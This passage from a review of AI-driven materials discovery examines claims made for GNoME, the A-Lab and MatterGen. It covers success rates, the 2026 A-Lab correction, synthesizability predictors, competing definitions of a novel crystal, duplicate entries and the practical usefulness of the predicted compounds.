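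The 736 matches are about 0.2 per cent of the 381,000 stable crystals, but this is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. The success rate can't be calculated from the matches, because the ICSD does not record failed attempts. It would be 92 per cent if chemists had attempted 800 of the crystals, and 10 per cent if they had attempted 7,360.

Merchant and colleagues also checked 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since their snapshot. GNoME had found 2,202 of them, or 69 per cent, and the structures agreed for 91 per cent of those. This shows that GNoME covers much of what other researchers find. However, the Materials Project also adds hypothetical compounds, so some of these matches are between two sets of calculations.

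To measure a failure rate, researchers have to choose predicted compounds in advance, try to make them and report every outcome. The A-Lab came close to this.

### The A-Lab's test

The A-Lab paper appeared in *Nature* on the same day as the GNoME paper, and Merchant and Cubuk were among its authors. The team took its targets from the Materials Project and also checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. The experiment therefore tested computed stability in general rather than a sample of GNoME's list.

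Szymanski and colleagues began with Materials Project entries that are labelled "theoretical", meaning that they do not appear in the ICSD, and that lie less than 10 meV/atom above the hull. They dropped compounds with fewer than three elements, those with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, those with unusual charges, and types that are hard to handle, such as sulfides. They also removed compositions found in a handbook or in a dataset of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications, which left 432 candidates. According to calculations, 146 of these should remain stable in contact with oxygen, carbon dioxide and water at furnace temperatures. From those, the team picked 58 for which starting powders were easy to get.

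For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and recorded an X-ray diffraction pattern, in which the positions and heights of the peaks reflect how the atoms are arranged. Software identified the phases present. If the target made up no more than half of the product, a planning program selected other recipes to try until one worked or none were left.

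The original paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets (71 per cent) in 17 days. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that calculations could effectively identify "new, stable and synthesizable materials".

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected publicly within days. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes (about 27 compounds) were probably known disordered versions of the ordered compounds the team had predicted. The two versions give nearly the same diffraction pattern, so a program that has only the ordered version for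 comparison will report a match.

Palgrave also told Chemistry World (2024) that the software had fitted the patterns at a "completely novice human level" and had misidentified some phases. He concluded that the A-Lab had probably made no discoveries. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, thought the approach deserved high-level publication. But she pointed out that many of the products gave identical patterns, because the A-Lab had made several substituted variants of the same compound and counted each as new.

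Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's two leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He published more data, which he said confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but said the aim had been to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one target, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 and left 4 inconclusive, because other known phases could explain the same peaks. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

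| | Original paper (2023) | Corrected paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71 per cent) | 36 (63 per cent) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes that gave the target | 37 per cent of 355 | 30 per cent of 353 |

*Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review published in February 2026, still reports the original figures of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

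The correction settles the argument over novelty in the critics' favour, but in it Szymanski and colleagues do not concede that the A-Lab failed to make its targets. The two sides judge this by different standards. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the sample has the right composition and basic structure, even when elements that occupy separate sites in the calculated structure have mixed. Many of the compounds that Leeman and colleagues identified as known disordered phases therefore still count as successes, but they fail the stricter standard, which requires the predicted arrangement of atoms.

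Leeman and colleagues' finding also limits how far the 63 per cent can be generalised. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. If chemists had already made a compound, possibly in disordered form, the A-Lab was very likely to succeed with it. The rate for compounds that nobody has made is likely to be lower. Di Gianluca and colleagues' results with three-element compounds also suggest a lower rate. Even counting disordered and partly ordered versions as successes, at most 16 of their 34 samples (47 per cent) matched the prediction.

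The A-Lab also tried no compounds far above the hull as a control, so its results cannot show how much of its success came from choosing targets near the hull. Within the narrow range they tried, Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relation between decomposition energy and success. Six of the seven metastable targets formed or gave inconclusive results, as did 34 of the 50 stable ones. Only seven targets were metastable and all the targets were close to the hull, so this doesn't contradict the broader statistics. It does suggest that small differences in energy near the hull have little influence on what forms.

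The 17 failures are at least as informative as the successes. Sixteen of them were stable according to DFT:

- *Slow reactions* (11 targets). Each had at least one step that released less than 50 meV/atom. When the team ground two of the failed samples again by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, both targets formed.
- *Evaporation and glass formation* (2 targets). These were CaCr2P2O9 and Mo(PO3)5.
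- *Errors in the calculation* (3 targets). For example, all attempts at La5Mn5O16 gave LaMnO3, a well-known compound that DFT places 120 meV/atom above the hull. If its energy were corrected, La5Mn5O16 would no longer be on the hull.

The remaining failure, Ta4PbO11, was metastable, and its stable competitors formed instead. Szymanski and colleagues say the success rate would rise to 70 per cent with the two reheated samples included and the three miscalculated targets left out. Including the reheated samples is reasonable for judging whether the compounds can be made, but leaving out the miscalculated targets is not a fair way to judge computed stability, because it removes the cases in which the computed stability was probably wrong.

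### Learned predictors of synthesizability

Several groups have trained neural networks to predict directly whether chemists can make a compound. The ICSD provides plenty of positive examples, but there are almost no confirmed negative ones, so most groups use positive-unlabelled learning, which treats reported compounds as positive and everything else as unknown. One common version trains many classifiers on different subsets of the data and combines their predictions for the unknown compounds. Those that differ most from the reported compounds get low scores. These predictions fill in the missing labels, and a final model trained on the completed data gives each new compound a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 usually counts as synthesizable.

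These models recognise about 80 to 90 per cent of the known compounds held back from training. To test how they treat compounds that are unlikely to be made, Schlesinger, Szymanski, Bartel and colleagues used Chemeleon to generate 2,673 three-element oxides absent from the ICSD and the Materials Project. They estimated the oxides' energies with the learned potential CHGNet and scored the oxides with four published predictors. They considered a compound unlikely to be made if it was more than 100 meV/atom above the hull, or if Γ for its best recipe exceeded 100 meV/atom. Only 427 of the oxides, or 16 per cent, were within both limits.

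| Predictor | Input | All oxides judged synthesizable (per cent) | Within 100 meV/atom of the hull (per cent) | More than 200 meV/atom above the hull (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | Formula | 77 | 89 | 56 |
| SynCoTrain | Structure | 72 | 77 | 66 |
| PU-CGCNN | Structure | 50 | 58 | 39 |
| SynthNN | Formula | 14 | 23 | Falls to about 0 |

Three of the four main predictors accepted at least half of the oxides. They also accepted between 39 and 66 per cent of the 679 least stable ones, which chemists would make only in exceptional cases. These three also responded weakly or not at all to Γ, so they overrated compounds that have no selective recipe. A fifth model, TSDNN, accepted 98 per cent of all the compounds. The four main predictors agreed on only 14 per cent of the oxides.

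SynthNN behaved differently from the other models, accepting 40 per cent of the oxides near the hull with Γ below 100 meV/atom and 18 per cent of the rest. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that its training data may explain this. The other models were trained on hypothetical compounds from databases, which may resemble real ones, while SynthNN was trained on artificial formulas, many of them unrealistic. SynthNN may also be too strict, since it accepted only a quarter of the 136 oxides computed to be stable.

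Because this assessment judges the predictors by thermodynamics, it would penalise a model that had correctly learned which compounds can exist far above the hull. The 100 meV/atom limit also looks somewhat tight, given that 16 to 20 per cent of the compounds in the Materials Project that have been made exceed it. And Γ applies only to recipes with two solid starting materials and no solid by-products, whereas the predictors are meant to cover every method of synthesis. These limitations may excuse some of the disagreement near the thresholds, but they do little to excuse the predictors for accepting two thirds of the oxides that lie more than 200 meV/atom above the hull.

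Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues make a stronger case for a learned predictor. They trained SyntheFormer on Materials Project entries from 2011 to August 2018 and tested it on entries from 2019 to 2025. Given one compound that chemists had made and one without a synthesis record, it scored the made compound higher about 73 per cent of the time. It also gave high scores to Y6Fe(SiS7)2 and BaYb2F8, which had no synthesis record when the team collected the data but which chemists later reported making.

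Across the whole dataset, SyntheFormer recovered 94 per cent of the compounds that have been made, while a cut-off at 100 meV/atom above the hull recovered 84 per cent. The two methods accepted about the same number of compounds with no synthesis record. SyntheFormer also recovered 95 per cent of the 7,132 made compounds that the cut-off rejects. But about two thirds of the dataset had been used to train the model, so the comparison favours SyntheFormer. The test on later entries is more reliable, and there its ranking was clearly better than chance but far from decisive.

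### The missing failures

The developers of these predictors cannot count false positives because there is no list of compounds that chemists cannot make. A model that accepts every compound recovers all the known ones and so gets a perfect score on the usual test. Without such a list, Schlesinger and colleagues had to use thermodynamic limits instead.

The labels also depend on what chemists have chosen to do. A compound can be missing from the ICSD because it cannot exist, nobody has tried to make it, or someone tried and did not publish the failure. In Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues' data, 49.8 per cent of the training entries had a synthesis record but only 1.02 per cent of the test entries did. The share fell this far in a few years because the Materials Project had added large numbers of calculated compounds, and chemists had had less time to make the new ones. A model trained on such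 labels learns how closely a compound resembles those that chemists have chosen to make and report. This resemblance is another proxy for synthesizability, with different errors from those of the hull.

Publishing failed experiments would help, but a failure is evidence about the recipe more than about the compound. In the A-Lab, 70 per cent of recipes failed, although most of the targets eventually formed. Six targets gave no yield with the first recipes and formed only after the software changed the starting powders. Two of the 17 recorded failures succeeded after more grinding and a hotter furnace. A dataset of failures would therefore need to include the starting powders, temperatures and heating times, so that a model could learn which routes fail without labelling the compound itself impossible.

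## What counts as a new compound

The A-Lab's developers and their critics used "novel" in different senses. The same ambiguity affects GNoME and the generative models, whose developers report thousands of new crystals. *LeMat-Bulk* (2025), which merges several databases of computed crystals, notes that the field has no universally accepted benchmark for deciding whether a generated material is new.

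### Five tests of novelty

Researchers apply at least five tests, and a crystal can pass some of them and fail others:

- *A new composition.* The database has no entry with the same formula. GNoME's developers used this test to decide which substitutions to try.
- *A structure that software cannot match.* A program compares the crystal with the entries in a database and finds none close enough. The SUN rate relies on this test.
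- *A new prototype.* No known compound has the same arrangement of atoms, whatever its elements.
- *A new region of a phase diagram.* Chemists have never reported a compound or solid solution of these elements near this composition.
- *A surprise to an expert.* A chemist who knows the literature cannot get to the crystal from a known compound by swapping similar elements.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, call a compound compositionally new if nobody has reported its formula, even if its structure type is known. They call it structurally novel only if no known structure type is an adequate precedent. In their view, AI models have so far produced new compositions within known families of structures, but no new structure types.

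### How substitution multiplies formulas

GNoME's predicted crystal DyHo2Rh9 shows how easily a program can produce new formulas. Cheetham and Seshadri recognised that it has the same structure as CeNi3 and many other compounds. This structure has two sites for rare earths, one with twice as many atoms as the other. In the prediction, dysprosium occupies the site with fewer atoms and holmium occupies the other.

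Any of the 15 lanthanides could go on the smaller site and any of the other 14 on the larger, which gives 210 formulas. If a database lists only the compounds with a single lanthanide, all 210 count as new compositions. But neighbouring lanthanides normally mix at random over both sites, so DyHo2Rh9 and HoDy2Rh9 would be two points on one solid solution between DyRh3 and HoRh3, and the 210 formulas would reduce to 105 such pairs. If all the lanthanides mix freely, the formulas all belong to one solid solution, or perhaps to a few if the largest and smallest don't mix. A structure with three such sites would give 2,730 formulas, and a program can generate as many again by replacing rhodium with another metal.

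Cheetham and Seshadri found many entries of this kind. Tb16HoEr3Ir12, for example, is Ln5Ir3 with three different rare earths as Ln, and chemists have made Ln5Ir3 with virtually every rare earth. AcEr3B24 is a hexaboride like the well-known LaB6, with actinium and erbium in a fixed pattern that makes the cell four times as long.

Song, Pang and Cheng (2026), in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, measured how much the choice of test matters. They merged 55 databases into a reference of 14.6 million distinct crystals and compared nine sets of proposed crystals with it. GNoME's results, next to those of Cheetham and Seshadri's manual check of ten random entries, were:

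| A crystal counts as new if | Share of GNoME's crystals that count as new |
|---|---|
| No entry is the same crystal | 96.7 per cent |
| No entry has the same formula | 91.0 per cent |
| It also has no entry with the same ratio of elements (such as AB2C9) and the same space group | 45.0 per cent |
| An expert cannot trace it to a known structure | 0 of 10 entries |

Two features of the reference affect these figures in opposite directions. More than 14.2 million of its crystals are computed candidates, so a match often shows only that someone else had calculated the crystal. Unrecorded formulas are easier to find among compounds with many elements, and 87.4 per cent of GNoME's crystals have four or five elements, compared with 29.2 per cent of the reference's. Song and colleagues warn that even when such a formula is absent, someone may have reported the compound.

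The choice of reference also determines whether the test can separate good generators from bad ones. When Song and colleagues looked for exact matches in the Materials Project alone, at least 97.9 per cent of every set counted as new, including the crystals produced by random enumeration. With all 55 databases, the share of new formulas was 60.0 per cent for CDVAE, 34.0 per cent for MatterGen, 16.7 per cent for random enumeration and 0.2 per cent for CrystaLLM, a language model. CDVAE's high score is weak evidence of quality, since most of its crystals are far from stable. A program can always produce new formulas by proposing implausible ones, so novelty means little unless the crystals also pass a test of credibility.

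GNoME scores even higher for novelty when its compounds are compared by their combination of elements instead of their exact formula. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compares 5,000 of its public entries with 81,531 formulas from the ICSD since 1980. Only 3.6 per cent have the same set of elements as any of those formulas, but 76.8 per cent have the same ratio of elements, such as 1:1:1, as at least one. The paper concludes that the novelty lies in which atoms occupy the positions, not in the prototype. A shared ratio is weak evidence of a shared arrangement, since compounds with the same ratio can have many different structures. A new set of elements is also weak evidence of new chemistry. For example, a compound of dysprosium, holmium and rhodium would count as new in a database that had DyRh3 and HoRh3 but nothing containing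 all three elements. The paper also warns that the 5,000 entries are a curated selection, and that its figures are upper bounds on their novelty.

### What matching software compares

Most developers compare structures with StructureMatcher, a program in the pymatgen library. It tries to overlay two crystals by changing the choice of cell and shifting the atoms. With the default settings, it counts them as a match if the cell edges differ by less than 20 per cent, the angles by less than 5 degrees, and the atoms by less than 0.3 of the typical spacing. In a crystal with 20 cubic ångströms per atom, an atom can be about 0.8 ångströms out of place and the crystals can still match.

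These limits are loose, but the program as developers normally use it compares only crystals with the same formula. It therefore misses the most common kind of variation, in which one element replaces another in a known structure. GNoME's K3Nd(AsO4)2, for example, has cell edges within 4 per cent of those of the known phosphate K3Nd(PO4)2, and Cheetham and Seshadri call the two structures virtually identical apart from the lower symmetry of the prediction. A chemist would look for this match because arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, but the program counts the arsenate as a new crystal because its formula is different.

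Novelty checks can also miss matches because the reference data are incomplete. MatterGen's developers included disordered ICSD structures in their reference data, but *CrystalGRW* (2025), which describes another generator, notes that access to these structures requires a licence. Its own novelty check used 845,995 materials from the Materials Project and Alexandria, without the disordered ICSD structures. Song and colleagues found that 57 of the 58 A-Lab targets had formulas missing from the experimental entries. When they added the formulas of disordered compounds, the number fell to 36.

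Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, tested how many generated crystals could also be made by substituting elements in training structures. They generated 10,000 crystals with each of five models trained on MP-20, and kept those that had plausible charges and lay within 100 meV/atom of the hull. They called a crystal a duplicate if it matched a training structure. For each of the others, they took up to six similar training structures, replaced their elements with those of the generated crystal, relaxed the resulting structures with a learned potential, and checked whether any matched the generated crystal.

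| Source of crystals | Duplicates of training structures (per cent) | Reachable by substitution (per cent) | Neither (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5 | 60.6 | 18.9 |
| Crystalite | 29.6 | 60.5 | 9.9 |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3 | 80.3 | 11.4 |
| Held-out crystals from MP-20 | 5.4 | 88.4 | 6.2 |

Across the five models, duplicates and substitutions made up 81 to 92 per cent of the crystals. Chemeleon2 was trained with reinforcement learning to avoid duplicates and did produce fewer of them, but it replaced them mostly with substitutions. Its share of crystals that were neither was only in the middle of the range for the five models. MatterGen produced no cubic crystals that were neither duplicates nor substitutions, although its training data covered less than 5 per cent of the possible cubic arrangements with up to 20 atoms.

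Counting every crystal in the "neither" category as new also overstates novelty. One of MatterGen's crystals in that category was a training structure with a nickel atom removed, and another was two training structures stacked together. Older search programs that add, delete and recombine atoms could probably have found both.

### Exact duplicates

Some entries on GNoME's list fail every test of novelty because they duplicate other entries. Widdowson and Kurlin (2024), in *The Crystal Isometry Principle has made transparent the black boxes*, reported more than 1,000 pairs of identical files listed as different entries. In December 2025, Chawla's news article *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, in *Chemical & Engineering News*, gave a more precise count of 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, 43 triplets and one quadruplet. Critics were calling for the retraction of the GNoME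 paper at the time.

Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, leads the group that found these duplicates. A file describes a crystal by a cell and the atoms inside it, but infinitely many cells describe the same crystal, so two very different files can represent the same one. His group compares the distances between atoms. Its simplest measure is the average distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour, second nearest, and so on, which does not depend on the choice of cell.

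If the three counts do not overlap, removing the repeats would delete 1,313 entries, or 0.3 per cent of the list. That hardly changes GNoME's total and is a weak reason on its own to retract the paper, but the repeats do show that the list was published without a basic check. Identical crystals have identical energies, so if one copy is on the hull, the other is too, and no stability test could have removed it. Daniel Widdowson, a doctoral student in Kurlin's group, told Chawla that the duplicates were hard to explain because relaxation after a substitution should have moved the atoms.

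The group's larger claim is that more than 10 per cent of the stable crystals may be near-duplicates, typically a known crystal with an atom or two replaced. That would be at least 38,000 entries, but whether they are errors depends on the definition of a new compound. Experimental databases also contain many near-duplicates, for good reasons. *Duplicate dilemma* (2026), a response by Johnson, Bruno and colleagues from the staff of the Cambridge Structural Database, points out that the database holds more than 90 determinations of a single compound, ROY, which is known for its many polymorphs. Unlike these repeated measurements, duplicate predictions add nothing useful.

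Kurlin, in his own *Duplicate dilemma* (2026), replies that databases need an exact definition of sameness. If a program treats slightly different crystals as the same, a long enough chain of small changes connects any two crystals. This is why StructureMatcher's count of unique crystals can depend on the order in which it compares them. Kurlin calls two crystals the same only if a rotation and a shift match every atom exactly. This definition is consistent, but two measurements of the same sample count as two different crystals. Kurlin accepts that researchers must work with near-duplicates in practice, so someone still has to decide how large a difference matters.

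### New prototypes and ten random entries

The 45,500 new prototypes that Merchant and colleagues reported are a stronger claim to novelty than the number of formulas, because replacing one element with another throughout a crystal does not create a new prototype. However, regularly ordering two elements that share a site can create one. In Na3KCl4, for example, potassium replaces a quarter of the sodium in table salt in a regular pattern. This splits the metal site in two, and the chlorine site also splits, because some chlorine atoms have only sodium neighbours and others have both metals. Software that identifies a prototype by its space group and occupied sites finds four sites instead of two and counts a new prototype, even though every atom is almost exactly where it was in table salt.

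Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random from GNoME's list and found a similar known structure in the ICSD for each. Only one of the ten had the same space group as its known counterpart. The others usually had lower symmetry, which is what artificial ordering produces.

Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11 is the most instructive of the ten, because neither its formula nor its cell looks familiar. Cheetham and Seshadri traced it in three steps:

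1. Hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar pairs of elements in the periodic table, so they almost certainly share sites. Niobium probably joins them in a compound this rich in metal. Together they make up 4 + 11 + 1 = 16 atoms, which turns the formula into M16Ir8N4, or M4Ir2N.
2. A search of the ICSD for zirconium, iridium and nitrogen found Zr4Ir2N, which chemists had reported in 1967.
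3. Zr4Ir2N has a cubic cell four times as large as the predicted one. But the predicted cell has three equal edges at angles of 59.7 degrees. At exactly 60 degrees, such a cell is the smallest repeating unit of a face-centred cubic crystal, whose usual cubic cell is four times as large.

The prediction is therefore Zr4Ir2N, slightly distorted and with some of its zirconium replaced. Cheetham and Seshadri write that the structure and composition would be new only if zirconium, hafnium and niobium occupied separate sites, which they consider unlikely. Dividing 16 positions among three elements, with at least one atom of each, gives 105 possible compositions, so a program could derive that many formulas like this one from a single known compound.

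Ten entries are too few to refute the claim of 45,500 prototypes. If each new prototype occurred only once among the 381,000 crystals, about 12 per cent of the crystals would have one, and a random sample of ten would contain none 28 per cent of the time. The sample conflicts more sharply with the automated comparison by Song and colleagues, in which 45 per cent of GNoME's crystals matched nothing on any test. If that many had new structures, all ten crystals in a random sample would have known counterparts only about once in 400 tries. The results probably differ because the software counts ordered versions of mixed crystals as unmatched and the chemists do not.

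Cheetham and Seshadri expect GNoME's list to contain some new structure types, but not many. Entirely new types are rare in inorganic chemistry, which they relate to Linus Pauling's 1929 rule that most crystals are built from a small number of recurring units.

GdNiSn4 is a recent example of a new structure type. Zhang and colleagues grew crystals of it and found alternating layers of two known structural units, an arrangement that no entry in the ICSD or the Materials Project shares. According to DFT, it lies on the hull. The team then tested whether two generators, MatterGen and DiffCSP++, could find the structure. Neither did within the number of samples allowed, even though DiffCSP++ was given the correct space group and site symmetries. The test was demanding because the team did not relax the generated structures before comparing them.

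The same work shows that a composition test can also reject a new structure. The Materials Project already listed the related compound LuNiSn4, but with a structure that an earlier experiment had determined wrongly. Zhang and colleagues found that it has the same new structure type as GdNiSn4. A search that skips every formula already in the database, as GNoME's did, would have missed the correct structure of LuNiSn4.

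### The dispute over TaCr2O6

Zeni and colleagues, who developed MatterGen, asked the model for crystals with a high bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, and chose one of its predictions, TaCr2O6, to make in a laboratory. The predicted crystal has the structure of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, with tantalum and chromium in a regular pattern that makes the cell three times as long. They heated chromium metal with tantalum oxide and obtained the rutile structure, but with the two metals in random positions. They reported it as a disordered version of their prediction, with the composition Ta1/3Cr2/3O2.

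Juelsholt argues that MatterGen's compound is a known phase. Chemists reported TaCrO4, which has the same disordered rutile structure but equal amounts of the two metals, in 1971 and published its structure in 1972. The cell edges of the two reported structures differ by at most 0.6 per cent. The same structure occurs across a solid solution from pure CrO2 to about 65 per cent tantalum, a range that includes MatterGen's composition. The 1972 structure is in the ICSD and in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check novelty.

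Juelsholt also disputes the composition of the team's sample. Peak heights in a diffraction pattern depend on which metals occupy a site and how much the atoms vibrate. Zeni and colleagues' fit set the vibration to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt refitted their data with realistic vibrations and got Ta0.43Cr0.57O2, with a chromium oxide impurity of 10 per cent by weight instead of 2 per cent. On that estimate, the sample is closer in composition to the known compound TaCrO4 than to the predicted one.

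Juelsholt had to correct for an instrument whose details he didn't have, and he says his composition may also be wrong. His fit implies that about 64 per cent of the metal atoms in the sample are chromium, and the original fit implies 68 per cent. Both are close to the target of 67 per cent, so the metal totals don't settle which fit is right. Charge counting favours Juelsholt's. If tantalum has its usual charge of +5, the chromium in TaCr2O6 must average +3.5, whereas TaCrO4 needs only the common charge of +3.

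Zeni and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of error by including disordered structures in their reference data and using a matching program designed to recognise an ordered crystal as a version of a disordered one. Juelsholt suggests that the program failed because the 1972 report describes the same structure rotated by 90 degrees. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since matching programs of this kind search for such rotations. The difference in composition is a simpler explanation, because a program can allow two metals to share a site and still treat a ratio of 1:2 as different from 1:1.

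Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. He credits them with acknowledging the problem of disorder in their paper and with releasing the data that made his reanalysis possible. Among MatterGen's other published predictions, he found no known compounds except some iron-based oxides, such as Mn5Fe3O8, which Zeni and colleagues had already described as probable ordered versions of disordered rock salts.

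His title says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", which goes further than his evidence. He agrees that nobody had reported the exact composition Ta1/3Cr2/3O2, and none of the training structures he identifies has that ratio of metals. They are versions of TaCrO4, with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and Ta2CrO6, with twice as much tantalum as chromium. The evidence does support his narrower conclusion that the prediction is one more point on a known solid solution. TaCr2O6 therefore counts as new by composition, but not by prototype, region of the phase diagram, or surprise to an expert.

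### When a new composition matters

Juelsholt accepts that a new composition in a solid solution can be a discovery if nobody had previously considered that solid solution or that part of the phase diagram, or if the exact composition gives a better property. Small changes in composition can have large effects. For example, La2CuO4 is an insulator, but it becomes a superconductor when strontium replaces about 8 per cent of its lanthanum. TaCr2O6 does not qualify on the second ground either, because Zeni and colleagues measured a bulk modulus of 169 GPa for their sample, below the 181 GPa that other researchers had found for TaCrO4.

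Google DeepMind defends GNoME's list against Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism on similar grounds. According to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* (2026), the company says it checked every compound for novelty. It argues that dismissing a structure because it looks familiar makes no sense, since many useful materials, from phone components to sunscreens, came from swapping a single atom.

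The history of the field supports this argument. Negishi and Walsh found that 88.4 per cent of the held-out crystals from MP-20 could be reached by substitution, and they note that chemists have often found new compounds this way. Cheetham and Seshadri also write that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds chemists already knew, and that a larger stock of compounds should make breakthroughs more likely. They found GNoME's overall compositions credible and were impressed that it proposed Ga2Nb20Os8, a new composition in a well-known family of alloys.

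However, the company's defence applies best to full substitutions. Replacing all the titanium in barium titanate with zirconium gives a separate compound with its own properties, which deserves its own entry. DyHo2Rh9 and HoDy2Rh9 are different, because if the two rare earths mix, both entries describe samples of one continuous phase. These two ratios of dysprosium to holmium differ from the others only in that they fit a small repeating cell.

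Song and colleagues recommend that developers report the share of unrecorded formulas separately from the novelty of the atomic arrangement. For GNoME, that would mean presenting the 91 per cent as a count of formulas. Counting distinct phases would also require grouping entries that belong to the same solid solution. Cheetham and Seshadri's proposed filter for chemically similar elements would be a simple first step.

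## What makes a compound useful

A crystal can have a new formula and be stable according to calculations without being useful, so Cheetham and Seshadri reserve the word "material" for substances that have shown some function. They also object to the GNoME paper's phrase "stable materials known to humanity", because the search left out polymers, glasses, composites and metal–organic frameworks, which are also materials.

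A defender can reply that a catalogue does not have to prove a use for every entry, and that the ICSD doesn't. The U.S. Department of Energy puts the number of known inorganic compounds at 100,000 to 200,000 and says that researchers have certain fundamental properties for only 200 of them. Fewer than 1 per cent have experimental data in the open literature. By the strict definition, chemists could not show that most of the compounds they have made are materials, yet nobody proposes to delete them from the record. This is a good defence of GNoME's list but a weaker one of DeepMind's claim of "technologically viable materials", which needs evidence about function.

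The critics also raised a practical objection in interviews for 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. Cheetham said that he would not look for a material with a particular function by combing through two million compositions, and that the search should focus on specific needs. Schoop pointed out that chemists already know of about 50,000 unique crystalline inorganic compounds but know the properties of only a fraction of them, so predicting properties might be more useful than predicting more compounds. One chemist spending five minutes on each entry would need about 16 working years to read GNoME's published list. In practice, a user would filter the list by computer, so its usefulness depends on how well the filters work and what the list contains.

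### Entries with radioactive elements

Many entries contain an element that hardly anyone could work with. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 crystals with promethium, actinium or protactinium, and another 23,529 with technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these are 41,667 of the 384,870 crystals, or about 11 per cent.

Actinium alone appears in about 6,754 entries. A tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium's longest-lived isotope, which has a half-life of about 22 years, and laboratories can make only milligrams more by irradiating radium with neutrons. Ionic compounds of actinium have no industrial applications, and the few known ones have the same structures as the corresponding lanthanum compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri therefore consider predictions such as AcPO3 impractical and not very novel.

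Computed stability cannot flag these entries because DFT calculations do not include nuclear half-life. A filter that excludes six elements would remove them all, and the A-Lab's team applied a similar filter before choosing its targets.

The objection is much stronger for actinium than for plutonium. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium, neptunium and technetium in quantity, and chemists who study spent fuel have a reason to want the compounds of these elements in a database. Cheetham and Seshadri focus their conclusion on promethium, actinium and protactinium, which exist only in minute amounts. The list would still have 343,203 entries without the compounds that contain any of the six elements.

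### The uses GNoME's developers proposed

Merchant and colleagues offered their list of crystals for others to screen and did not claim a use for each one. They gave three examples of such screening, using filters from earlier studies.

The largest group was layered crystals, whose atoms form sheets with only weak bonds between them. These crystals interest developers of electronics and energy storage. The number of stable ones rose about fifty-fold, from about 1,000 to about 52,000, while the whole catalogue grew about ninefold. Partial substitution may account for some of the difference, because one layered parent can produce many layered variants with slightly different metals. A layered structure makes a crystal worth testing for useful electronic behaviour but doesn't show that it has any.

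Another filter selected for solid electrolytes. In most lithium batteries, ions travel between the electrodes through a flammable liquid. A solid that conducted ions equally well would make the battery safer and could let it store more energy. Merchant and colleagues filtered by lithium content and excluded transition metals, which can let electrons through as well as ions. They found 528 promising conductors, 25 times as many as the study that introduced the method.

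The last filter left 15 oxides of lithium, manganese and other transition metals that might replace LiCoO2, the cobalt compound in many rechargeable batteries. Earlier work had found nine. The 15 are stable relative to the Materials Project, an easier test than the new hull, but a laboratory could realistically try to make all 15.

Cheetham and Seshadri call the lithium conductors encouraging but object to their chemistry. Lithium ions move most easily among large negative ions with loosely held electrons, such as telluride and iodide, which chemists call soft. Because soft ions lose electrons easily, they tend to break down at the voltages inside a battery. Hard ions such as oxide and fluoride survive those voltages, but they bind lithium tightly, so their compounds usually conduct it poorly. The proposed conductors contain soft ions, so Cheetham and Seshadri consider them "somewhat pointless"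 as solid electrolytes.

This verdict may be too harsh, since battery companies are developing sulfide electrolytes, which have a similar weakness, and protecting them with coatings on the electrode particles. But a good electrolyte must both conduct well and resist breakdown, and these properties tend to conflict, so a long list of good conductors may contain few good electrolytes. Merchant and colleagues' evidence for all three uses is computational, and they did not make or measure any of the candidates.

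### The case for a longer list

Cheetham and Seshadri, who are critics of GNoME, argue that most breakthroughs have come from exploring compounds that chemists already knew. They base this on their earlier study of cases such as high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, in which they found that neither design nor luck was the usual route. This is one of the best arguments for GNoME's list, because if they are right, a longer list is worth having even if nobody can say in advance which entries matter.

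Magnesium diboride, MgB2, fits this pattern. Chemists had known the compound since the 1950s, but physicists didn't find until 2001 that it superconducts at up to 39 K. MgB2 was already available to test, however, while most of GNoME's crystals have not been made and some will never form as predicted. The historical argument therefore only partly applies to them.

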